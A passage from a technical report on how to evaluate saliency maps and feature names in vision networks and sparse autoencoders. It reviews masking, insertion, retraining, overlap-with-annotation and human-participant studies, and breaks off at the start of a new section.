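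*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes patch vectors instead of covering parts of the image. It finds the patch features that support an SAE feature of the CLS token, moves the patch vectors along the combined direction of those features, and uses another model to turn the result back into an image. This image may look more natural than one with grey squares, but the second model could introduce other changes.

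*Poly-CAM* says that looking at the map remains the "golden standard" and that scores like these should never replace it. But looking would be a circular test of a feature's name, because a viewer who expects a "leg colour" map to highlight the legs will prefer maps that do, whether or not the feature's score depends on the legs.

### When the scores disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues asked whether such scores are consistent enough to rank attribution methods. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and made class maps with four methods. They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network.

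Their main score is the average drop in the output over L steps of removal:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x) − f(xₖ))

where xₖ is the image after k pixels have been replaced, k runs from 1 to L, and the result is averaged over all images. If the most relevant pixels go first, a good map gives a large value. If the least relevant go first, it gives a small one. Tomsett and colleagues replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either with the average colour or with random colours.

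When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant were replaced first, the ranking was roughly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. This is partly because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour also leaves the edge in place and only changes the contrast.

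They also tested whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

where the two terms are the observed disagreement between the rankings and the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking every time, and 0 means random rankings. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest they found was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. Without it, the highest was 0.37. A method that wins on average may therefore give a worse map of the particular photograph someone is looking at.

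Different scores also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and scores from removing the least relevant first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77 across methods. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied only one network, so their results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

Some disagreement between insertion and deletion is legitimate, because insertion tests what is enough and deletion tests what is needed. Some also comes from how the tests are set up. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original insertion test as starting from a blurred image and the original deletion test as setting pixels to zero, so the two differ in filling as well as direction. When testing a feature, it makes sense to use the same fillings in both tests and to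 report the curves as well as the areas under them.

### Why retraining doesn't carry over to features

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to address the problem that images with parts removed are unfamiliar to the network. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, trains a new network of the same design on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with grey squares, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

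Retraining can't test a saliency map for an SAE unit or a neuron, because the new network learns its own features. Its unit 512 may be unrelated to unit 512 of the old network. Even if researchers found a similar unit, its behaviour wouldn't show what had activated the original.

A concept score keeps its name after retraining, so ROAR can be applied to it, but ROAR measures where the images contain information about the label, not which part of that information a particular network uses. Suppose a "leg colour" score depends on the legs. If researchers remove the legs from all the training photographs, a new network can learn to infer their colour from the head. Accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR would wrongly suggest that the original map, which highlighted the legs, was unfaithful.

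It also needs a map for every training image, and it scores an attribution method as a whole, so it can't show whether an individual map is right.

### An insertion test on sparse-autoencoder features

Han and colleagues applied the insertion test directly to SAE features. CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation) is their name for interpreting a feature from its attribution map, as they did with the "Despair" unit. They trained a separate SAE for each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million patches from ImageNet.

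The test started from a blank image and compared four attribution methods with a ranking by activation. AttnLRP did best of the four. The ranking by activation puts the patches where the feature is most active first, as people do when they name a feature from its activation map.

The attribution rankings did much better than the activation ranking across the layers. For the "Despair" unit, the activation ranking begins with bare floor, while the attribution ranking begins with the pills. More surprisingly, attribution also helped a little with features that are active on the object they represent, so even for these features, the most active patches aren't always the most important. A "roaring face" feature, for example, depended on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

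In their summary, Han and colleagues say that these rankings are better at both recovering and suppressing activations, but the paper reports only insertion results. They also ran a deletion test but, according to a poster on the same work, left it out because removing the selected patches immediately set the activation to zero, so every method got the same score. Leaving the patch at the measured position in place, or measuring the value before the ReLU, might have made the test usable. The insertion results show that the highlighted patches are enough to recover a feature's activation, but not that they are necessary.

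The test is also limited by its blank background. A few patches on an empty canvas are very unusual input for CLIP, and a feature may respond to them differently than to the same patches in a full photograph. Repeating the test with blurred or average-coloured backgrounds would show whether AttnLRP's lead depends on the blank background.

Han and colleagues' estimate that about 14% of the features at layer 22 are active away from their cause is less secure. It rests on only 100 features, so even with perfect labels, the true rate could be between about 9% and 22%. The labels are also imperfect, since they depend on a judgement that Han and colleagues call inherently subjective. In the layers before the ninth, all the displaced features were active only on the CLS token, so they could hardly have counted as anything else.

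This was a workshop paper about one model. Its insertion result is a good reason to prefer attribution maps to activation maps when naming features, but the result is an average, so it doesn't confirm that any particular map is accurate.

### Masking the named part

If a model outputs concept scores, researchers can test whether a concept's name fits its score by covering the part of the image the name refers to, without using a saliency map. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this systematically in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). For each concept j and image x, they define a local region Lⱼ(x), the smallest part of the image that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not change the score gⱼ. They measure this in three ways, averaging over k concepts.

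Locality leakage looks for the worst possible change outside the region:

(1/k) · Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over every x′ identical to x inside Lⱼ(x)

Locality intervention uses only real images from the dataset:

(1/k) · Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over every x′ in the data with the same label for concept j

Locality masking covers one region at a time. If Mⱼ(x) is the image with the region of concept j covered, the effect of covering the relevant part is

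(1/k) · Σⱼ |gⱼ(Mⱼ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|

The effect of covering an irrelevant part is calculated the same way, but Mⱼ is replaced by masks for concepts whose regions don't overlap j's, and the results are averaged. If a score is grounded, covering the relevant part should have a large effect on it, and covering irrelevant parts should have a small one.

Raman and colleagues first used artificial images with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The concepts are "is square" and "is triangle" for each position. The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help a network predict the concepts at another. They also ran tests on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using ten objects from COCO as concepts. CEM and ProbCBM are CBM variants that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number.

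| Data and model | Leakage | Relevant part masked | Irrelevant part masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, ordinary CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, ordinary CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The ordinary CBM for shapes has the worst possible leakage, yet it responds to masks almost exactly as it should. If a network is certain at first and then loses all information about the shape, its scores should change by 0.5 on average. Suppose it gives every covered position the same score m. The score then changes by 1 − m when the concept was present and by m when it was absent. With equal numbers of both, the average change is 0.5 whatever m is.

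The leakage is so high because the search can change every pixel outside the region in whatever way affects the score most. Suppose a square detector adds 1 for a square at its own position and also has stray weights of +0.01 or −0.01 on 400 other pixels. Covering another shape might change 100 of these pixels by 1 each, but the positive and negative effects mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 0.1. A search that sets each of the 400 pixels to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight can add 4, four times as much as the square adds.

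Both results are correct, because the region that drives the feature depends on which changes are allowed. It is nearly the whole image if specially designed changes are allowed, but only the named shape if changes are limited to ordinary ones, such as replacing or hiding a shape. Ordinary changes are more relevant to whether the feature's name is right, while specially designed ones matter if someone might tamper with the image.

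In the networks Raman and colleagues tested, leakage was never below 0.4 and rose with depth, even when they held the number of weights or the receptive field constant. After training on adversarial images, leakage was still 0.6 or more. They recommend CEM and ProbCBM partly because these models have lower leakage, but the masking results for shapes count against these models, because covering the wrong shape changed their scores almost as much as covering the right one.

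On CUB, the two kinds of mask had almost the same effect on the ordinary CBM. Covering the named part changed a concept score by 0.113 on average, and covering a different part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the network still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered. Raman and colleagues attribute this to correlations between body parts, which would also help the network with photographs where the tail is hidden. On COCO the difference was larger, though covering the wrong object still had about two thirds of the effect of covering the right one.

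The masks on CUB are rough because the dataset gives only the centre of each part. Raman and colleagues masked every pixel within 30% of the image's width from that centre, except those closer to the centre of another part. Some masks probably missed part of their target, which would make the two numbers more alike. They filled the masks with black, but average colours gave similar results. The similarity of the two numbers is more informative than their small size, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and scores that start near zero cannot fall much. The averages could hide a few concepts that do depend on their named parts.

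The intervention measure is harder to interpret. It compares images with the same label but doesn't require them to look the same inside the local region. A network that confidently gets every label right scores close to zero, even if it predicts leg colour from the head. Raman and colleagues found that training on more combinations of concepts lowered the measure, to 0.06 for shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO with half the combinations. But training on more combinations also meant training on more images, which may explain some of the improvement.

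They also prove a theorem about correlated concepts. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly and wants to predict concept j from them. It has s clues of the form "if concept i has the value r, then j has the value q". Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α when it applies, and applies to at least a share β of images. The theorem says that some predictor using only these clues has an error of at most

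α + (1 − β)ˢ

The predictor goes through the clues, uses the first one that applies, and guesses if none does. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound on its error is about 0.05. A "tail colour" score could therefore be 95% accurate without using the tail.

The proof multiplies probabilities as though the clues applied independently, but the theorem doesn't state independence as a condition. If three clues always apply to the same half of the images, the error bound for α = 0 is 0.125. But the predictor has to guess on the other half, and if concept j is equally likely to be present or absent there, the predictor is wrong on 25% of all images. The theorem is about correlated concepts, so its formula may understate the error. The basic point still holds, since a single perfectly correlated concept is enough to predict another. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, while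 the masking results suggest that training on CUB produces a similar one.

### Removing the feature instead of the input

Covering a patch and suppressing a feature are both called ablation, but they test different claims.

| Change | Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a region | the feature's activation | whether the region drives the feature |
| Cover a region | the network's output | whether the region affects the output by any route |
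| Suppress the feature | the network's output | whether the network uses the feature |

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, provide an early example in which both kinds of ablation affect the same behaviour. They studied a small convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game with coins, moving enemies and buzzsaws. They found directions in one layer that seemed to detect these objects, then changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one direction v. This has the same effect as replacing each activation vector a with

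a − (v · a / v · v) · v

For example, if v is (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The researchers tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
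| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature caused many more collisions with buzzsaws and hardly any other failures, so the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more collisions than removing the feature did, which shows that the agent had other ways of detecting them. The experiment doesn't show that only buzzsaws activate the feature, and in one frame the network mistook the agent's own grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A feature-level map of that frame could have revealed this error, which could not show up in the collision counts.

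Suppressing a feature, like removing part of the input, requires choosing a replacement value, because zero may be unusual for that feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, define the effect of a language-model feature by replacing its value with its average over many prompts. Measuring this for each of about two million SAE units would take too long, so they estimate it from the gradient and then test the leading candidates by raising or lowering their values while the model generates text. Like a gradient map, the estimate is poor where the output has levelled off.

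One of their units shows that the texts that activate a feature can suggest a different name than its effects do. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments. Raising its activation made the model's writing provocative and aggressive, and they named it the "provocative" feature. The intervention supports that name for the unit's effect, but finding out whether provocative wording or the political subject activates it would require a token-level map.

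Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used feature ablation to check attribution scores. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, rather than each word's contribution to a feature. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

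For the nonlinear classifier, the attribution methods agreed with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28) and didn't predict the direction. SHAP wasn't necessarily wrong. Its scores for the linear classifier are exact by construction, yet they also matched the effects on GPT-2 poorly, so much of the mismatch may arise because the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently.

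In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the text so that they knew the cause of the change. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a review or added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then measured how well the scores identified the features whose activation had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | Picking out changed features | Correlation with the effect of ablating them |
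|---|---|---|
| Sentiment phrase added | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.254 |

They suggest that deleting a word causes small changes in many features, so no single one stands out. The test's design may also have contributed. They read the features at the last token, and the added phrase is always at the end, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere in the review. They also measured the ablation effects on the edited text, where a feature that responded only to the deleted word is already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Adding the phrase at the beginning of some reviews, and scoring the original text as well as the edited one, would help separate these explanations.

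## Comparison with regions marked by people

If people have outlined the wings in a set of photographs, researchers can measure how well the saliency map of a "wing" feature matches the outlines. The test is popular because large annotated datasets already exist and the result is a single number. We would expect a high score when the feature depends on the wings and the map shows this correctly. But the score can also be high when neither is true, or low when the map is correct.

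### Scoring a map against an outline

Suppose a map has a score for each of 196 patches, and the wing covers 10 of them. The researcher picks a threshold and keeps the patches above it. If 8 patches remain and 6 of these are on the wing, the intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the area that the two regions cover together:

IoU = 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5

Precision is the share of highlighted patches that are on the wing, here 6/8. Recall is the share of wing patches that the map highlights, here 6/10. All three measures depend on the threshold, as the table shows for a single map.

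| Threshold | Patches highlighted | Of these, on the wing | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Low | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers often try many, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the share of the image that the object covers, which is 0.05 for a wing that fills 5% of the photograph and 0.4 for a sky that fills 40%. The same score is therefore further above chance for a small object than for a large one.

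Precision is usually more relevant than recall for checking a feature's name. A wing detector may respond only to the pattern at the wing's tip, and a faithful map would highlight just those patches. The map's IoU with the marked wing would be low, although nothing is wrong with the feature or the map.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel of each map. If that pixel is inside the marked region, it counts as a hit, and the final score is the share of images with a hit. This works with rough boxes. It also works with datasets like CUB that mark only the centre of each bird part, if the researcher counts pixels within some distance of the centre as hits. But it ignores the rest of the map, and large regions are easy to hit by chance.

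The playing-card experiment used another measure, the share of positive relevance that falls inside the region. If the positive scores add up to 20 and those on the wing add up to 14, the share is 0.7, compared with 0.05 for an even spread. This measure needs no threshold, but faint scores across a large background can add up to more than a bright spot on the wing.

Patch size also limits the score. If an object as large as one patch is centered on the corner where four patches meet, the highest possible IoU is 0.25, which comes from highlighting all four.

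### Naming units by overlap

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made overlap with labelled regions a standard way of naming units. Researchers compare a unit's activation map with the labelled regions for many concepts, name the unit after the best match, and count it as a detector of that concept if the overlap is high enough.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the 2020 follow-up, uses a low IoU cut-off of 4%. A map and a labelled region of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. Two unrelated regions that each cover a fifth of the image would have an IoU of about 11% by chance. But a strict activation threshold can make a good detector fail. If a unit's map covers 1% of the image and lies entirely within a sky that covers 30%, the IoU is only 3.3%. The number of "detectors" in a network therefore depends on both thresholds,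 and means little unless both are given.

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) applied the same idea to SAE units. They trained SAEs on the patch vectors of a CLIP model and treated each unit's activation map as a rough outline of an object. They compared these maps with the outlines of 150 categories in 2,000 images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. They matched units with categories by choosing the pairs with the largest area under the precision–recall curve on separate training images.

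| Map | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| SAE activation | 0.399 |
| Attention in LLaVA-NeXT | 0.302 |
| Attention in BLIP-2 | 0.098 |

LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2 generate text about images, and their maps show how strongly they attend to each patch when given a category name. The SAE result varied little across four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002. It was best for large regions such as lakes and worse for small objects, as one would expect with patches.

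The comparison favours the SAE because the researchers chose its units using outlined training images, whereas the other two models received only a name. The comparison is still good evidence that some SAE units are active mostly on recognisable objects.

Choi and Lim say their maps, which they call "spatial attributions", show which regions are responsible for an activation. But these are activation maps, so the cause can be outside the highlighted region, as with the "Despair" unit. Choi and Lim also cover the highlighted region and measure the effect on CLIP's score for the class, rather than on the unit's own activation.

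### Choosing the best of many features

An SAE has thousands of units, so one of them may match an outline by chance. How much these chance matches raise the score depends on whether the same unit has to match in every image.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, report both versions of the score. Their concept foundation model adds an SAE with 8,192 units to CLIP, and they scored the units' activation maps. For a measure they call locality, they find the unit with the highest IoU for each labelled region in each image, and average the results. For consistency, they average each unit's IoU with a label over the images in which both appear, and only then pick the best unit for the label. Two invented units show the difference:

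| | IoU with the wing, photograph 1 | IoU with the wing, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Locality is 0.6 because a different unit scores highest each time, but consistency is only 0.35. Only consistency is relevant to a claim like "this unit detects wings". On PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined object parts, the model scored 44.3 for locality and 15.3 for consistency, where 100 is perfect. On COCO-Stuff, which labels both objects and backgrounds, it scored 44.5 and 13.1.

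Their tests of other designs, with SAEs trained on ImageNet, show that locality can be misleading. Replacing their SAE with one that used an ordinary sparsity penalty raised locality on PartImageNet from 43.4 to 48.0 but lowered consistency from 15.4 to 2.8. Almost every outline had a unit that fitted it reasonably well, but hardly any unit kept fitting the same part across images.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also scored attribution maps, made with LRP, for two other models whose concepts have one value per image. Locality on COCO-Stuff was 17.9 and 20.0 for these models, compared with 44.5 for the team's own model. This doesn't show that activation maps are better than attribution maps, because the models differ too. A correct attribution map may also highlight only the few patches that the concept depends on, which lowers its IoU.

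In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule than locality. For each ADE20K category, they choose one SAE unit for all images and calculate its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A patch counts as highlighted if the unit's activation there is above zero. They divide the unit's F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained to recognise the category from the same patch vectors, leaving out categories on which the classifier does badly. A unit that scores 0.48 where the classifier scores 0.8 gets 60%.

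Allowing more units to be active at each patch had opposite effects under the two scoring rules. In the model of Wittenmayer and colleagues, going from 6 to 128 active units per patch raised locality on PartImageNet from 39.9 to 50.2. In an ordinary TopK SAE tested by Mencattini and colleagues, going from 8 to 128 lowered their score from 58.0% to 48.3%. The models and datasets differ, but the scoring rules may explain the opposite effects. More active units provide more candidates for the best match in each image. They also add weak activations, which count fully when the threshold is zero and reduce the precision of any single unit.

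Mencattini and colleagues claim that SAEs split visual concepts into fragments. A "grass" unit, for example, may have holes in its activation map where other units activate instead. They attribute this to SAE training, which treats each patch as independent of its neighbours. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, has one group of units meant to agree between neighbouring patches and another for local detail. With TopK and about 16 active units per patch, it raised the score from 57.5% to 65.4%, but the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell from 70.4% to 52.4%.

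Spatial-SAE's maps are also activation maps, and although they fill in the holes and match the outline better, they are less useful for finding what caused an activation. Spatial-SAE calculates the first group of units at a patch from the surrounding patches, without using the patch itself. If one of these units is active on a patch of grass, the activation comes entirely from the vectors of the neighbouring patches, so the bright patch on the map is no longer even its direct source.

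Tidier maps aren't always more accurate. When Mencattini and colleagues increased the penalty for disagreement between neighbours 100-fold, units followed region boundaries more closely by another measure, but their match with labelled categories fell sharply.

Both studies also leave out photographs without the named object. Mencattini and colleagues score a unit for "grass" only on images that contain grass, and the consistency score of Wittenmayer and colleagues requires the label to be present. A unit that covers grass perfectly would therefore get the same score even if it were just as active on green carpets in photographs without grass.

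### Overlap without grounding

A map can overlap substantially with a part even when the feature's score hardly depends on whether the part is there. The clearest example comes from *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025). CLIP-based concept bottleneck models need no concept labels, because each concept score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a phrase such as "tail".

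They first compared images of the same class in which a part was visible with images in which it wasn't.

| Dataset | Average score, part visible | Average score, part not visible |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 |

For images of a different class without the part, the averages were 12.73 and 14.82. The score therefore depends much more on the class than on the part. On ImageNet, the score separated images with and without the part no better than chance (0.495, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without the part include more close-ups, which may have raised those images' scores.

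They then made maps of the same scores. CLIP's image vector includes a sum of the contributions that attention heads bring from each patch to the CLS token, so its similarity with the phrase can also be split by patch. They call the result an activation map, but it is a form of attribution. It is close to the direct feature attribution that Kissane and colleagues used for text and has the same limitation.

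On ImageNet, these maps had a mean IoU of 46.17% with the outlined parts. The maps alone make the concepts look reasonably well located, but the scores did not indicate whether the part was present. One explanation is that the part contributes when it is visible, and other evidence for the class compensates when it isn't. The 46.17% may also overstate the maps' accuracy, because segmentation studies often average the IoU of the object with that of the background. If this study did, a map that highlighted nothing would score 47.5% for a part covering 5% of the image.

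To improve the scores, Kazmierczak and colleagues removed isolated bright patches, which they attribute to high-norm tokens. They then weighted each attention head by how well its maps overlapped with outlined parts in the training images. This raised the mean IoU to 47.74%. For whole objects, it rose from 57.14% to 60.22%, compared with 44.50% for Grad-CAM. Some of this gain is expected, since the researchers chose the weights to reward overlap.

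If the original score depends on the background, removing the background from the map makes it explain that score less well, even though the map overlaps better with the region people marked. Kazmierczak and colleagues avoid this problem in their bottleneck model by replacing the score with the sum of the new map. The new score was somewhat better at detecting whether the part was visible (0.596 instead of 0.495 on ImageNet), and the model's accuracy fell only from 73.55% to 72.80%. The gain in IoU was small and would not have shown that the score had improved.

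### What a high or low score can mean

The "leg colour" score from the start of the report shows how the quality of the feature and of the map combine.

| The score depends on | The map highlights | Overlap with the legs |
|---|---|---|
| the legs | the legs | high |
| the head | the head | low |
| the legs | the head | low |
| the head | the whole bird | some |

Low overlap can therefore come from a bad feature (second row) or a bad map (third row). Covering the legs and measuring the "leg colour" score shows which is the cause.

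The last row is a problem for any method that outlines whatever stands out in the image. Simple controls can detect it. Suppose the maps of a "wing" feature have an average IoU of 0.50 with outlined wings, and other maps of the same photographs score as follows:

| Control map | Average IoU with the wing |
|---|---|
| A fixed bright spot in the centre of the image | 0.30 |
| The output of an edge detector | 0.25 |
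| The map of a "beak" feature | 0.45 |

The numbers are invented, but the first reflects photographers' real tendency to put their subject in the middle. A map that ignores both the image and the network can therefore do well, especially in the pointing game. The third is the most worrying. As with the bird and the coffee cup, the researcher first has to confirm that the two features have different driving regions. If they do, an IoU of 0.45 for the wrong feature would mean that the method mostly outlines the bird, and only the remaining 0.05 would be specific to wings.

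These controls should highlight the same number of patches as the map under test, because IoU depends on size. A blank map is also a useful control when the measure counts correctly labelled background pixels. If a part covers 10% of the image, a blank map gets 90% of the pixels right.

A low score can also mean that a feature makes sensible use of context. A small white shape is more likely to be a boat if there is water around it, so a good boat detector may depend on both. A faithful map would then include water outside the outline. Such a map contradicts the claim that the feature depends only on the boat, but not the claim that it detects boats. That claim would be false if the feature were active on empty water or missed boats on land.

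Relying on context can be a serious problem when a dataset rarely shows the object without it. Choi and Lim estimate that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles were taken on beaches. A "turtle" feature that depends on sand would be right most of the time, but its saliency map would overlap little with the turtles people outlined, which would be a useful warning.

### When no label fits the feature

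Defenders of a feature with low overlap often argue that the dataset has no label for what the feature represents. ADE20K's 150 categories, for example, do not include blue feathers. Even a perfect map of a "blue feathers" unit could have a low IoU with an outlined bird, because most of the bird may not be blue.

This defence is reasonable for SAE units, but not for the concept scores in an ordinary CBM, whose names were fixed before training. Wittenmayer and colleagues name their units automatically by finding the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to the unit's direction. They report that units for shapes or textures without a common name sometimes get the name of an object with a similar shape, such as "pigs knuckles". Comparing that unit's map with outlined pigs' knuckles would test the name, but a low score would not be evidence against the map.

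Some measures avoid labels. For example, Wittenmayer and colleagues use DINOv2 to check whether the regions a unit highlights in different images are similar. This replaces people's categories with those of another network, and it may favour their own model, which uses an earlier DINO model to smooth CLIP's patch vectors. Without the smoothing, the score fell from 0.561 to 0.442.

Mencattini and colleagues showed a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the seven images that activated a unit most strongly, with the unit's activation map drawn on top. They asked the model to describe what the highlighted regions had in common and to rate how well the maps covered it. They didn't give the model the dataset's label, so a unit for something unlabeled could still get a high rating. Spatial-SAE's maps got better ratings than those of ordinary SAEs.

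However, the test covered only the units that best matched a labelled category, so it provides little evidence about units that match none. The rater also inferred the concept from the same highlighted regions that it then judged, which makes a good rating easier to get. Seven strongly activating images also can't show what the unit does at lower activations.

Any low score could be blamed on a missing label, so that explanation needs to be tested. If a unit matches "bird" poorly and "blue feathers" seems a better name, the researcher can ask people to outline blue feathers in new photographs without showing them the maps. The photographs should include blue birds, birds of other colours and blue objects without feathers. If the unit's maps match the new outlines much better than control maps do, and the unit stays inactive on the blue objects, the missing label was a good explanation for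 the low score.

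## Experiments with human participants

To test whether people understand a feature, researchers show them an explanation of it and ask them to predict how the feature will respond to new images. The researchers can then compare these predictions with the feature's measured activation. Measuring how much a map overlaps with outlined parts of an image tests whether the map matches what people would point to, but not whether people who see the map understand the feature.

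### Predicting the effect of a cover

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment closest to a test of feature-level maps, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They studied channels of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, and measured each channel's activation as its average over all positions. For each channel, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square with a uniform colour in each of two copies. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly, which requires some idea of which part of the photograph drives the channel.

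Most participants also saw nine reference images to help them. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowdworkers who completed 18 main trials. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Condition | What the reference images were | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | no reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic | images that a computer optimised to activate the channel | 67% |
| Natural | photographs that activate it strongly | 66–67% |
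| Mixed | five such photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Blurred | such photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |

The margins of error were 3 to 5 percentage points. Reference images helped, but no kind was significantly better than another. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

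Simple rules that use no information about the channel did almost as well as the participants. Choosing the copy in which the cover hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time. Choosing the copy in which the hidden pixels varied less, for instance because the cover was on plain sky, was also right 63% of the time. Much of the participants' success could therefore come from knowing what photographs usually contain.

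The blurred images are the closest to a saliency map in this experiment, because they keep only the patch that mattered in each reference photograph sharp. The researchers chose that patch by its effect on the activation, so it didn't depend on a gradient method that might be unfaithful. Participants who saw the blurred images did no better than those who saw the whole photographs. Showing people where a feature's evidence is may not be enough for them to recognise the same evidence elsewhere. But a patch of fixed size is a crude map, and blurring the rest removes context that could help people identify what is in the patch.

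The average also includes some pairs that were hard because the two covers had nearly equal effects on the activation. Even someone who understands the channel well could choose wrongly on these pairs. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more.

### Recognising images that activate a feature

People do much better when they compare whole images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which ten participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They correctly chose the strongly activating photograph 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they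 were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images.

A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with convolutional networks. Having only one reference image made the task harder, and participants answered correctly 73% of the time for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones.

The gap between 92% accuracy for whole images and 67% for covers matters for naming features, because people can succeed with whole images even when their name for a feature is much too broad. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who thinks it responds to dogs will usually choose the right photograph when the alternative shows a car, but may choose wrongly when one cover is on the dog's eyes and the other on its body. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the size of the gap doesn't measure this effect exactly.

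*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the whole-image task to test whether larger or more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. It compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

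With natural reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Units were no easier to predict in models with more parameters or more training data, and the newest designs in the comparison did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The study tested single units, so it doesn't show whether SAE units in today's larger models are easier to understand.

The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy choice between the most and least activating images in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not always easy to predict with less extreme images. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that lower activations often come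 from very different inputs, and is a reason to distrust a unit's name when it is based on only a few top examples.

### Adding maps to the explanation

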